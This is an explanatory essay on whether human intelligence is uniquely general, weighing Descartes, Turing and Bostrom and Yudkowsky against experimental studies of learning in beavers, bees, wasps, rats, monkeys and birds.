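# Human general intelligence as the ability to learn almost anything, and whether machines can match it

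## What does it mean to say that human intelligence is general?

General intelligence is the ability to learn to solve many different kinds of problem, including kinds that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the learner for. The usual example is human beings, whose ancestors hunted and gathered and who now fly aircraft, fill teeth and prove theorems. (Psychologists also use the phrase for a different concept, the statistical factor that people's scores on different mental tests share.) Most other animals seem to do a few things very well and to have little ability to learn others. Machines were limited in the same way for most of the history of computing, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for the more general kind of machine they had not yet built. Philosophers asked whether people really differ this much from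 everything else, and whether a machine could ever match them, well before computers existed.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compare humans with bees and beavers. Bees are good at building hives and beavers at building dams, they write, but bees make no dams and beavers are unable to learn hive-building. People can pick up both skills by watching the animals, which they call "a unique ability among biological lifeforms". They used the comparison to explain what AI still lacked in 2011. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not play checkers, and they thought it resembled a bee in that respect.

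The claim about bees is only that they don't build dams. This is weak evidence about what bees could learn, since most people don't build dams either. The claim about beavers is much stronger because it concerns what they could learn. To support it, someone would have to give beavers the chance to learn and observe that they fail.

They also write that it is "debatable" whether human intelligence is "truly general", since people are plainly better at some mental tasks than at others. They claim only that it is "significantly more generally applicable than nonhominid intelligence". This is much more modest than "unique", because it makes generality a matter of degree. The claim may also be narrower than it looks. Zoologists now usually count chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans as hominids, which would exclude the animals most likely to be counterexamples. But the word probably has its older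 sense here, covering only humans and their extinct relatives. Either way, the claim is not that people have universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised generality to make a point about safety. The maker of a toaster can foresee nearly everything that will happen to it, but a general system acts in situations its designers did not foresee, just as people walked on the Moon though none of their ancestors had ever dealt with a vacuum. Nobody can therefore check such a system's behaviour case by case in advance. Whether the machine would matter morally is a separate question. They say the answer depends on sentience (the capacity for experiences such as pain) and sapience (capacities such as self-awareness and responding to reasons).

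### Descartes's universal instrument

René Descartes made a similar distinction in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined a machine in human form and asked how anyone could tell it from a person. He thought it might utter words, and even cry out in pain when touched in a certain spot, but could not put words together to answer sensibly whatever people said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". He also expected that it might do some things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal it was a machine.

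His explanation was that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in all kinds of situations, whereas the organs of a machine "need some particular disposition for each particular action". By a disposition he meant a physical arrangement of parts. He argued that a machine can act only through such arrangements, and that each one produces only one kind of action. Life presents so many different situations that a machine able to cope with all of them would need more arrangements than anyone could fit into it. Since people do cope, he concluded that they must have something more than an arrangement of parts.

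Descartes did not calculate how many arrangements a machine would need if it had a separate one for each situation, but the number grows quickly. If twenty yes-or-no facts bear on what to do next (is it raining, is the door locked, is the dog loose), they can combine in 2^20 ways, or a little over a million. Forty such facts can combine in about a trillion ways. Building a separate arrangement for each combination would become impractical long before the machine could handle an ordinary morning.

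Descartes's French phrase for "impossible" is *moralement impossible*, "morally impossible". Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, follows the Descartes scholar John Cottingham in taking it to mean impossible for all practical purposes. On this reading, Descartes was making an empirical bet about what mechanisms can do, and he left it to science to settle. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that Descartes conceded more to machines than this. On Newman's reading, Descartes never denied that a sufficiently complex machine could imitate everything people do, only that it could do so by thinking. The practical limit applied to a machine built like a human body, and God at least could make a better one. Descartes's flat statement that such machines would "inevitably fail" somewhere fits Wheeler's reading better, at least for machines that people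 might build. The dispute matters little for the question of breadth, though, because on both readings Descartes held that a machine's range comes from the number and complexity of its built-in arrangements.

Newman also describes how Descartes used the idea as a test. Descartes knew that animals do many things better than people, but this did not trouble him, because a clock also "tells the time better than our judgment does". He thought a creature that did such things by reason would show the same ingenuity elsewhere, so excelling at one thing and failing at the rest suggests a special mechanism. People still make this inference about machines. But human abilities are uneven too, so unevenness alone can't prove a lack of reason. At most it is evidence, which gets stronger as the gap between the best and worst performances widens. We also have to set aside failures caused by the body, as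 Newman notes that Descartes sometimes did, because a dog's silence is weak evidence about its mind if the dog lacks the throat for speech.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument leaves out the possibility that a machine could learn. If a machine could rearrange itself, its builder would need to supply only one arrangement instead of a million, provided that the first could produce the others when needed.

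Descartes recognised that a mechanism might change with use. He thought that animals were machines without reason, and he knew that people train them. In *Passions of the soul*, he gives the example of setters, a breed of gun dog. A dog naturally runs towards a partridge and away from a gunshot, but hunters train setters to stop at the sight of the bird and run towards it after the shot. In a letter of 1630, which Newman quotes, he reckoned that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and flee the next time it heard the music. He attributed such changes to the "animal spirits", a fine vapour that he believed flowed through the nerves. As Wheeler explains, he thought this flow could reshape the channels of the brain and so alter later responses.

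So Descartes's machine can learn, but only to a limited extent. In both examples, training attaches an existing response to a new trigger; the setter, for instance, could already stop and run. Wheeler describes the resulting machine as a collection of special-purpose parts, each of which may adapt, but only within its own narrow range of tasks. Descartes assumed without argument that no mechanism could go further and learn a kind of task for which it had no dedicated part.

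Alan Turing, a mathematician and a founder of computer science, dropped that assumption in 1950. The *Discourse* passage is often cited as a forerunner of Turing's test, in which a judge puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists several writers who have made the link. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, argues from Turing's personal papers that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he devised his own. But Turing imagined a machine that would start as something like a child and be educated, rather than have each response installed by its maker. He expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and he thought it a gross form of cheating to arrange the lessons so that the machine grew into a structure planned beforehand.

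Wheeler rejects the obvious reply to Descartes, that a digital computer can run general-purpose reasoning, because of the frame problem, which is the difficulty of telling which few of the many facts a system knows matter now. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot must fetch its power source from a room that also contains a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the power source, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. An improved robot tries to check every side effect of every plan before it acts, so it never acts. It needs to ignore what is irrelevant, but rules for identifying relevance help only if the robot can tell which of those rules are relevant, which requires further rules, and so on.

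A special-purpose mechanism avoids this difficulty. Wheeler cites Barbara Webb's robot model of the female cricket, which finds a mate by his song. Two nerve cells have response times that match the rhythm of the male's song, so other sounds don't steer her and she doesn't have to work out what they mean. But the mechanism can't do anything else. This leaves Wheeler with a dilemma, because general mechanisms have too many possibilities to consider and narrow ones can't account for the range of things humans can do. One way out he raises is to weaken the claim about reason. If "all kinds of situations" means a wide range of situations rather than any situation whatever, a large enough collection of specialised mechanisms might be enough, and human intelligence would be general but not universal.

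The objection was reasonable in 2008, when researchers tested both their reasoning programs and their learning networks in small, closed worlds. But like Descartes's, it is a claim about what mechanisms can do, and experiments can overturn it.

### Five claims in one contrast

The story of the bee and the beaver contains at least five claims, which should be judged separately because they need different evidence.

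1. **Animal competences are fixed-purpose.** A fixed-purpose behaviour serves one function and develops reliably in a species with little or no instruction. The way to check is to see what animals do when they grow up without a model to copy, or when somebody changes the problem.
2. **People can learn any of these competences.** This can only mean that people can solve the same problem by some means or other. No amount of study will enable anyone to secrete wax.
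3. **Only people can do so.** One other species that picked up a wide range of skills foreign to its ancestors would refute this, however dull the bees and beavers turned out to be.
4. **Machines resemble animals in this respect.** A claim of this kind goes out of date. It can be right about Deep Blue and wrong about a later system.
5. **Machines need not resemble them.** Here Descartes bet one way and Turing the other. A single working example would settle it in Turing's favour, whereas a run of failures would only make his side look less likely.

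None of these guarantees the next. If young beavers had to learn dam-building from their parents, the skill would no longer be fixed-purpose, but beavers might still be unable to learn anything else. If some ape or parrot proved to be a far broader learner than anyone had thought, people would no longer be the only broad learners, but they could still be the broadest by a wide margin.

### A carpenter learns to program

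Suppose a carpenter decides at forty to learn programming. Her *skill* at a task is how well she performs it now, regardless of how she became able to do it. She is highly skilled at hanging doors and has no skill at writing code. *Learning* is the improvement of skill through *experience*, meaning the data or interaction from which a learner learns. Her experience consists of tutorials, other people's code and error messages.

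Her *prior* is whatever she brings to programming before she has any experience of it, including reading, arithmetic and the expectation that when something breaks there is a cause. Some of this comes from evolution and a lot of it from forty years of living. What counts as prior depends on the task, because she once had to learn the arithmetic she now brings to programming. This makes it hard to compare learners. If she picks up programming faster than a teenager does, she may be the better learner, or she may just have started with more.

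*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. It is *near* when the tasks are alike, as when practice at hanging doors helps a carpenter fit windows, and *far* when they are not. If years of planning jobs before cutting the timber made her better at planning a computer program, that would be far transfer. Transfer can also do harm. The caution she learned because a bad cut wastes an expensive board might slow her down when programming, since a bad line of code usually takes only a few seconds to fix.

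General intelligence does not require far transfer, in which skills learned in one subject help with a very different one. A carpenter could become an excellent programmer even if carpentry contributed nothing, because she can learn both. Evidence that far transfer is weak would therefore not show that human learning is narrow, though it would rule out one explanation of its breadth.

"Breadth" is ambiguous. It can mean the range of things a learner does well now or the range of things it could learn to do. A newborn has almost none of the first kind of breadth but a great deal of the second. A machine that stores a million answers but can't add to them has only the first kind. Breadth also differs from learning speed, or *sample efficiency*, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A system that could master any board game, but only after playing more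 games than a person could in a thousand lifetimes, would have breadth but learn slowly.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky switch between the first two. They say that Deep Blue cannot play checkers, which concerns existing skill, and that a beaver can't learn to build a hive, which concerns what an animal could acquire. Descartes's test measures only performance, because he assumed that breadth of performance must come from reason. But suppose a stranger meets the carpenter ten years later, when she writes good software for a living. He can judge her skill from the software. To find out how well she learns, he would have to give her a task she has never tried, know what relevant knowledge and skills she already has, and count how many attempts she takes.

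## How fixed are the skills of bees, beavers and wasps?

A researcher can test whether an animal needs teaching by raising it where no other animal can show it what to do. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson did this with beavers and describes the method in *My Beaver Colony* (1968). The keeper bottle-feeds a young animal until it treats him as company, and can then study its "inborn" behaviour up close. From the summer of 1959, Wilsson's family lived with beavers, which regarded them as parents or as members of the group. The family presumably did not teach the beavers to build dams.

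According to Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver*, a popular retelling of the experiments, when Wilsson released the separately raised young into running water, they built dams using the same techniques as their parents. Where the water was still, or too slow to make a noise, his beavers burrowed into the mud and built nothing. But when he played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, they started to build. They always built on top of the loudspeaker, though the result often wasn't a dam.

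The first result suggests that a beaver can build a dam without a model to copy, though a beaver loose in a stream can still learn by itself which branches stay put. The loudspeaker result suggests that noise can set off building even where a dam would be useless. If so, beavers would be rather like Webb's robot cricket, which steers towards a song without working out what it means.

Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, watched one young beaver in and out of an experimental pond to find out what it responded to. Hartman compared its activity with the water level, temperature, flow, time of day and surrounding sounds. The beaver did not respond systematically to changes in water level, which is odd if it was trying to control the level. But it went to great lengths to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its noise, the beaver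 avoided changes in sound generally and the sound of flowing water in particular.

*Building activity of beavers* (Żurowski, 1992) reports that Hartman's beaver, unlike Wilsson's, fled to another, safer den when it heard the water and never built anything in response. So the sound does not always trigger building. A single young beaver in captivity is also weak evidence of what an experienced family does on a river.

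### Beavers on Polish rivers

Żurowski studied many more animals. From 1974 to 1990, he followed beavers that conservationists were returning to two lake districts in Poland. The beavers built 27 dams at 17 sites, and at 16 of those sites the water moved so slowly that a person couldn't hear it. The Krutynia, a river with plenty of noisy spots and willow to eat, had no dams in the stretch he examined. It was more than a metre deep, so a beaver there already had enough water to hide in. The review *Beaver* similarly reports that dams are mostly on small streams, normally less than 0.7 metres deep.

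The beavers also built where a new dam would be useful. On one forest brook, two groups had eaten the winter food near their ponds. Both built another dam a few dozen metres downstream, and the new pools let them reach fresh trees by water. The beavers rebuilt one of these dams three times after spring floods washed it away, twice in a different place.

Lodge building also depended on circumstances. Beavers started a lodge immediately at only about half of the new sites, and at some they waited for years. One beaver lived alone for six years in shallow burrows that kept subsiding. A second beaver arrived in 1987, Żurowski recorded the voices of four kits the following May, and the family had a lodge by autumn.

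He concluded that beavers build mainly for safety, and that the sound of water may matter because it lets them detect damage to a dam. This explanation fits the locations of the dams better than the theory that noise alone triggers building, but it is weaker as a claim about what beavers want, because he inferred the motive from those locations. A beaver following a few simple cues, such as shallow water and distant food, might build in the same places without any conception of safety. His test for noise also relied on human hearing. By Żurowski's account, Wilsson's own later scientific report listed sound as only one of several causes of building, along with the season, pregnancy, the presence of young and water rising into the nest.

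### Honeycomb and the waggle dance

A honeybee worker makes wax in glands on her abdomen, chews it and adds it to the comb, a hanging sheet with six-sided cells on both faces. The cells look identical, but building them takes more than repeating one set of movements. A colony needs larger cells for raising males than for raising workers, and the two sizes don't fit together neatly. Bees also start combs in several places at once, and the patterns seldom line up where the combs meet.

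Smith, Napp and Petersen (2021), in *Imperfect Comb Construction Reveals the Architectural Abilities of Honeybees*, used automated image analysis to see how the bees deal with this. The bees put cells of intermediate size between the small and large ones, combined irregular shapes in recurring patterns, and changed the tilt of the cells gradually. They started adjusting before they reached the join. The results were about as good as those of a mathematical model that could consider the whole comb, although each bee could sense only a small area around her.

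The researchers took this as a sign that workers anticipate problems. Perhaps they do, but we can't tell from a finished comb how a bee decided where to put the wax, and a good rule for responding to nearby walls might produce the same pattern. François Huber, a Swiss naturalist of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, had found something similar. When he put glass in the path of a growing comb, the bees turned the comb aside before they reached the glass. Gallo and Chittka (2018), in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, reviewed the research on comb-building and concluded that workers also have to learn some of the technique.

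The waggle dance, which a forager performs on the comb to direct other bees to food, provides clearer evidence of learning. She runs forward while shaking her body, circles back and repeats the run. The angle of the run gives the direction of the food relative to the sun, and its duration gives the distance. *Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance in Honey Bees* (Dong et al., 2023) reports on colonies of young bees set up with no experienced dancers to follow. The bees danced anyway, but their first dances were disordered, less consistent in direction and inaccurate in the distance they indicated. Bees that had been able to follow experienced dancers did not have these problems in their first dances.

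With practice, the untaught bees' dances became more orderly and gave better directions, but the bees never corrected the error in distance. So bees inherit a basic ability to dance, but they have to learn to dance well. This counts against the "little or no instruction" part of the definition of fixed-purpose behaviour, but not the "one function" part, because the bees were still learning from each other how to report the location of something outside the hive.

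### The wasp that keeps checking

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous example of mindless skill in an animal. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The story goes that this once happened forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in.

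Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story this way in 1963 and compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines in a computer. Dennett and the writer Douglas Hofstadter made it famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett used the story in the paper that describes his robot and its bomb, and Newman's paper on Descartes repeats it.

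Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story of the wasp and her cricket to an experiment that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879. Fabre did report moving one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as stubborn. But in a second colony, a wasp dragged her cricket straight in after two or three rounds, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. The next day, the wasps at a third site never did this. Fabre treated the stubborn wasps as normal and the others as exceptions, which suited his belief that God had created each species with its behaviour.

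George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists and Darwinians, repeated the test on another species of *Sphex*. On the first day, their wasp skipped the check at the fifth attempt. On the second, she skipped it after they had moved her grasshopper four times, and on the last, after seven rounds. She could therefore break out of the routine, but she didn't get quicker at it, so it is doubtful that she remembered the solution from one day to the next.

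Wooldridge had probably read about this result. Keijzer identifies his likely source as *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which describes the Peckhams' experiment in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' experiment. He also left out Fabre's name, so readers who knew nothing about insects had little chance of checking the story.

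Later experiments gave mixed results. In 1941 Gerard Baerends reported that a related wasp, which hunts caterpillars, repeated the routine as many as twenty times before she stopped checking the burrow. Walter Teschner found in 1959 that another species needed only three or four repetitions. He also noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so that they come out facing the prey. If such a wasp skips the trip, she has to find another way to turn. Teschner doubted whether anyone had ruled out the possibility that Fabre's wasps also used the trip to turn round.

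In a much more systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species to as many as fifteen different places near the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps went back inside to check all fifteen times. Ten stopped checking and pulled the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four kept going back to check, and five stopped checking and pulled the prey in.

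Keijzer is right that these figures refute the claim that every *Sphex* repeats herself endlessly. But of the 22 wasps that either completed the procedure or broke out of the loop, slightly more than half never changed their method. Brockmann thought the habit was useful because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily get stuck. A rule that is useful in nature can still keep a wasp repeating the same steps for as long as an experimenter keeps interfering.

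The test also covers only a tiny part of what these wasps do. Baerends's wasps looked after several nests at once. A wasp would first visit a nest without bringing anything, and how many caterpillars she brought later depended on what she had found. Baerends proved this with plaster nests in which he could change the number of caterpillars. The wasp could remember the state of several nests after inspecting each one once, and the effect could last into the next day. One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away while she turned round. After six failures she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, held it above the hole and braked it with her legs as she turned.

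Keijzer suggests that the simpler story survived because it was useful to people on both sides of the argument about minds and machines. Fabre could use the wasp to show how different instinct is from a human mind, while Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to suggest that human intelligence is also mechanical. That would explain why so few people had a reason to check the story. Keijzer also thinks the story appeals to a basic human habit of sorting things into agents and objects. The wasp seems to have purposes until the experimenter takes control of her, and then she suddenly looks like a machine. He offers both ideas as hypotheses.

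### Limits on learning

Even when animals learn, they learn some things more easily than others. The dog in Descartes's example learned to connect a violin with a whipping. Many psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century assumed that an animal could learn to connect almost any signal it noticed with any consequence.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested this in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966). They gave rats flavoured water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Finally, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise, offering flavoured water without the light and noise, and unflavoured water with them.

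The rats that had fallen ill avoided the flavour but went on drinking the water with the light and noise. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite. Whether the rats learned to avoid a signal therefore depended on which consequence it was paired with. Rats could notice the light and noise, since the shocked rats learned to avoid them, and the taste was strong enough to learn about, since the sick rats learned to avoid it.

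Garcia and Koelling suggested that natural selection had favoured animals that connect tastes with illness, which makes sense because poisonous food usually has a taste. The rats brought a prior to the experiment, in that they were readier to learn some connections than others. The result doesn't prove that they inherited this prior, because adult rats could have learned it from earlier meals.

Keller and Marian Breland found another limit while training animals for a living. They had studied with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist best known for showing how rewards shape behaviour, and by 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. That year they described some of their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*. One raccoon learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a box for food. When the Brelands required two coins, it held on to them and rubbed them together, sometimes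 for minutes, and dipped them into the box and pulled them out again. Raccoons handle food in much the same way.

Pigs had a similar problem. They quickly learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after some weeks they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them along with their snouts and tossing them in the air, as pigs do when they root for food. Making a pig hungrier didn't help. One eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and so didn't get enough to eat in a day.

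The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", meaning that trained behaviour shifts towards what the species does naturally, even when the animal loses its reward as a result. They were describing commercial training rather than a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from their report how often it happens. The pigs did learn to put money in a bank, at least for a while, although wild pigs do nothing of the kind.

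### Flexible means, narrow ends

"Fixed-purpose" is better understood to mean that an animal's purpose stays fixed while its method can change, because very little of the behaviour described here involves going through the same movements whatever happens. A car's navigation system, for example, can find its way around almost any closed road, including one that closed a minute ago, but it only ever directs a driver to an address.

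In this sense, learning doesn't automatically make a skill general. A bee that learns to dance better has become better at telling other bees where to go. Baerends's wasp has an impressive memory for her nests, but a species could remember nests that well and be hopeless at remembering anything else. An animal using the same ability to get a different kind of result would be evidence against a fixed purpose.

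Most of these studies can show that an animal uses its abilities for a narrow range of purposes, but not that it is unable to use them for anything else. Żurowski watched beavers behave as they normally do, and Brockmann's wasps had no reason to do anything but put food in a burrow. The Brelands came closest to testing whether animals can use their abilities in other ways, because they rewarded animals for doing tasks that had no place in the wild. The animals learned these tasks before they began to drift toward instinctive behavior.

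## How far can other animals learn beyond what they evolved to do?

A bumblebee has a brain about the size of a sesame seed, yet it can learn tasks as strange as the Brelands' piggy bank. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) put artificial blue flowers containing sugar water under a low transparent table, with a string attached to each one. The bees already knew that blue flowers held sugar and could see them through the table, but could reach one only by pulling its string. None of 291 untrained bees did this in their first five minutes. Of the 110 given a second chance, two succeeded, after moving the string by accident while trying other ways to reach the flower.

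Training worked much better. The researchers began with half the flower sticking out and moved it further under the table as the bee improved. Of 40 bees, 23 learned to pull the string, after an average of about five hours each. Bees also learned by watching a trained bee. Of 25 that saw one pull strings ten times, 15 succeeded at their next attempt. In another test, an experimenter moved the flower with thin threads in front of 15 bees. None learned to pull the string, though they may not have been looking.

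The bees probably didn't understand what the string was for. Watching a demonstration seems to have drawn them to the right place, where they learned by trial and error because each tug brought the flower closer. When the researchers coiled the string so that the first tugs had no visible effect, all 27 bees that had watched a demonstration failed. Crows may rely on the same visual feedback. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* describes evidence that New Caledonian crows new to string-pulling fail one version of the task if they can't see the food approaching.

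The skill also spread from bee to bee. Alem and colleagues put one trained bee in each of three colonies and let foragers visit the flowers in pairs. After 150 paired visits per colony, 54 of the 104 foragers could pull strings. In three colonies without a trained bee, none of the more than 150 foragers learned to do it. One trained bee died partway through, but foragers in her colony kept learning the skill.

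### Balls and boxes

Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to move a ball to a target for sugar. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), they compared bees that had watched another bee do this with bees that had seen the ball move by itself. The success rate was 99% for the first group and 78% for the second, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017). The demonstrators always moved the farthest ball, but the observers tended to choose the nearest one, even when it was a different colour. The observers had therefore learned something about the result as well as the movements.

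The bees' movements may not have been new. In Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal, then do it better*, the bee researcher Dave Goulson points out that bumblebees drag nesting material while walking backwards, which is also how they moved the balls. Descartes's setters likewise already knew how to stop and run. But a bee that drags a ball to a target for sugar is using the movement for a purpose it doesn't have in the nest.

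Bees apparently couldn't work out the next task alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before she could push a red tab to uncover the sugar. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, but no bee opened a box. Thirteen bees in two colonies had learned to open an earlier one-step box without a demonstrator.

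Even the trainers had trouble teaching bees both steps. They had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab and remove it gradually, and each demonstrator took about two days to train. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging beside a demonstrator, without receiving the extra reward.

Bridges and colleagues also suggest how a simple learner could have done this. Some demonstrators pushed the tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement. All five bees that learned had a squeezing demonstrator, and none of the five whose demonstrator pushed the tabs separately learned. Squeezing almost turns two steps into one and brings the first push closer to the sugar. A bee following close behind would have squeezed through the same gap, so she might have learned the movement without sophisticated copying.

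In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and colleagues reported in *Science* on a task that bumblebees had to solve without a demonstrator. They put a blue flower on the ceiling of an arena that was too low for the bees to fly in but slightly too high for them to reach the flower from the floor. To reach it, a bee had to roll a foam ball under the flower and climb onto the ball. About a century earlier, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had set chimpanzees a similar problem, and they had stacked boxes to reach a banana. Prisco reports in *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* that 75% of the fully prepared bees solved the task. Bees that had previously encountered only the flower, or neither the flower nor the ball, failed.

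To rule out luck, the researchers also hid the flower in one of two compartments, where a bee couldn't see it from the ball's starting point. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that 23 of 30 bees rolled the ball to the correct side. Bees that were guessing would do at least that well in only about one in 380 experiments. The bees could inspect the compartments before they moved the ball, so they may have needed to remember the flower's position only briefly.

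The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore as saying that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". This is a little misleading, because the researchers' description of their data, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), lists earlier sessions in which bees moved the ball to get a reward. Prisco explains that the ball had been covering the flower and the bees pushed it off. The unsuccessful groups had missed both this experience and the chance to get used to the ball, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

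Robert Epstein and colleagues showed in 1984 how much such a history can matter. They taught pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a toy banana. When the pigeons first saw the banana out of reach and the box some distance away, they pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. Pigeons that had never learned to push a box towards a target did not solve the problem. The bees had less help from their training, because they had only pushed a ball away from a flower and then had to do the opposite.

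### Learning to learn

In all these experiments, an animal learned a particular task. In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow asked whether learning many tasks would make rhesus monkeys better at learning the next one. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews Harlow's experiment and many later ones.

A monkey sees two objects, such as a red box and a blue funnel, with food under one of them. It lifts one. The experimenter then presents the same pair again, sometimes with their positions swapped, but with the food still under the same object. After a few more trials, the experimenter brings out a new pair, and the monkey has to learn which of those objects hides the food.

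On the first trial with each pair of objects, the monkey can only guess. That one guess is enough to reveal which object hides the food, so on the second trial the monkey should choose the same object if it found food and switch if it didn't. Its score on the second trial therefore measures how much it learned from the first.

Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 pairs. On the first 8 problems, they chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, barely above chance. On the last 112, they did so more than 90% of the time. If we assume that a monkey either knew the answer or guessed, it learned from a single trial on about 4% of the early problems and at least 80% of the late ones. The improvement took about 3,800 trials per monkey, with 50 on each of the first 32 problems, six on each of the next 200 and about nine on each of the rest.

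Earlier learning made the monkeys' later learning faster. They weren't just getting used to the equipment, since they normally practised lifting objects for food before the problems began, and they couldn't reuse answers from earlier problems. Harlow found that they gradually gave up habits that got in the way, such as sticking with a favourite object or trying the other object to see what was there. He called the result a "learning set" and thought the monkeys had acquired a general ability to solve such problems instead of hundreds of separate habits. Medin thought a less abstract process could explain the improvement, in which the effects of expected rewards carry over from one problem to the next.

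Variety seems to matter as well as practice. In one experiment that Medin reviews, 2,000 trials on six problems gave monkeys no advantage on new ones. In another, monkeys trained with only four objects, but they saw every pair, and each object in a pair was sometimes the correct one. These monkeys did very well on new objects straight away. Chimpanzees may need less variety. They practised on a single pair whose correct answer kept changing, and learned to repeat a choice that was right and switch after one that was wrong. They then applied this rule to new problems.

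Learning sets are the clearest evidence that an animal can learn to learn, but the animal improves mostly on similar problems. When monkeys that had practised telling colours apart switched to shapes, they started at chance again, although they then improved faster than they had with colours. *Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) quotes Harlow's similarly limited definition: learning to learn efficiently "in the situations the animal frequently encounters".

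### Tools for later

Some apes and birds seem able to prepare for a problem they don't yet face. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let bonobos and orangutans choose among tools they couldn't use yet. The apes took suitable tools away and brought them back an hour later more often than expected by chance. Some also did so after 14 hours.

*Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, 2017) reported similar results for ravens, which aren't known for using tools in the wild. The ravens learned that a tool opened a box of food. With the box gone, they picked that tool out from other objects and used it when the box returned, up to 17 hours later. They also saved a token they could trade to a person for food.

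Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens had already learned to connect the tool and the token with food, but not the other objects. A raven could therefore pick the right item because it had become valuable, without thinking about the future. Johan Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, supported this objection with computer simulations. His simulated learner formed only associations, but its choices matched the main patterns in both the ape and raven experiments.

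Osvath and Kabadayi defended their interpretation in a reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*. In their original experiments, the ravens had also taken account of how long they would have to wait before using an item, which a fixed liking for the item wouldn't explain. But Lind's learner could also value an object according to what followed it, so the ravens' success doesn't prove that they imagined a future event.

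In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Taylor and Suddendorf, with Markus Boeckle and others, later ran a stricter test. The crows saw one of two baited devices, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. Each device needed a different tool. The crows chose the tool for the device they had seen and ignored tools that had worked before. A general liking for useful tools can't explain this, because the right choice changed with the device. Remembering which tool went with each device still might, but the crows would have had to use that memory while the device was out of sight.

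New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, so it is hard to tell how far they have gone beyond what they evolved to do. In 2002, a captive crow called Betty became famous for bending straight wire into hooks to lift out food. Researchers later found that wild-caught New Caledonian crows bend plant stems when they make tools, so Betty's bending was less of an invention than it had seemed. Rooks are better evidence because they aren't known to use tools in the wild, but captive rooks that Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery tested in 2009 also bent wire into hooks.

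### Are other vertebrates equally intelligent?

The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982) that nobody had justified ranking species by such results, with apes and crows near the top. He proposed that non-human vertebrates, from fish to apes, do not differ in intelligence, either in the kinds of learning they can do or in how well they learn. A goldfish that fails where a monkey succeeds may not be able to see the objects properly, or may not be hungry enough. Macphail made an exception for humans and attributed their superior intelligence to language.

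Learning sets are a good example of what he had in mind. Early comparisons put monkeys well ahead of rats, partly because the problems were usually visual and rats rely heavily on smell. When Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave rats a series of odour problems in 1974, the rats also learned to solve new ones quickly.

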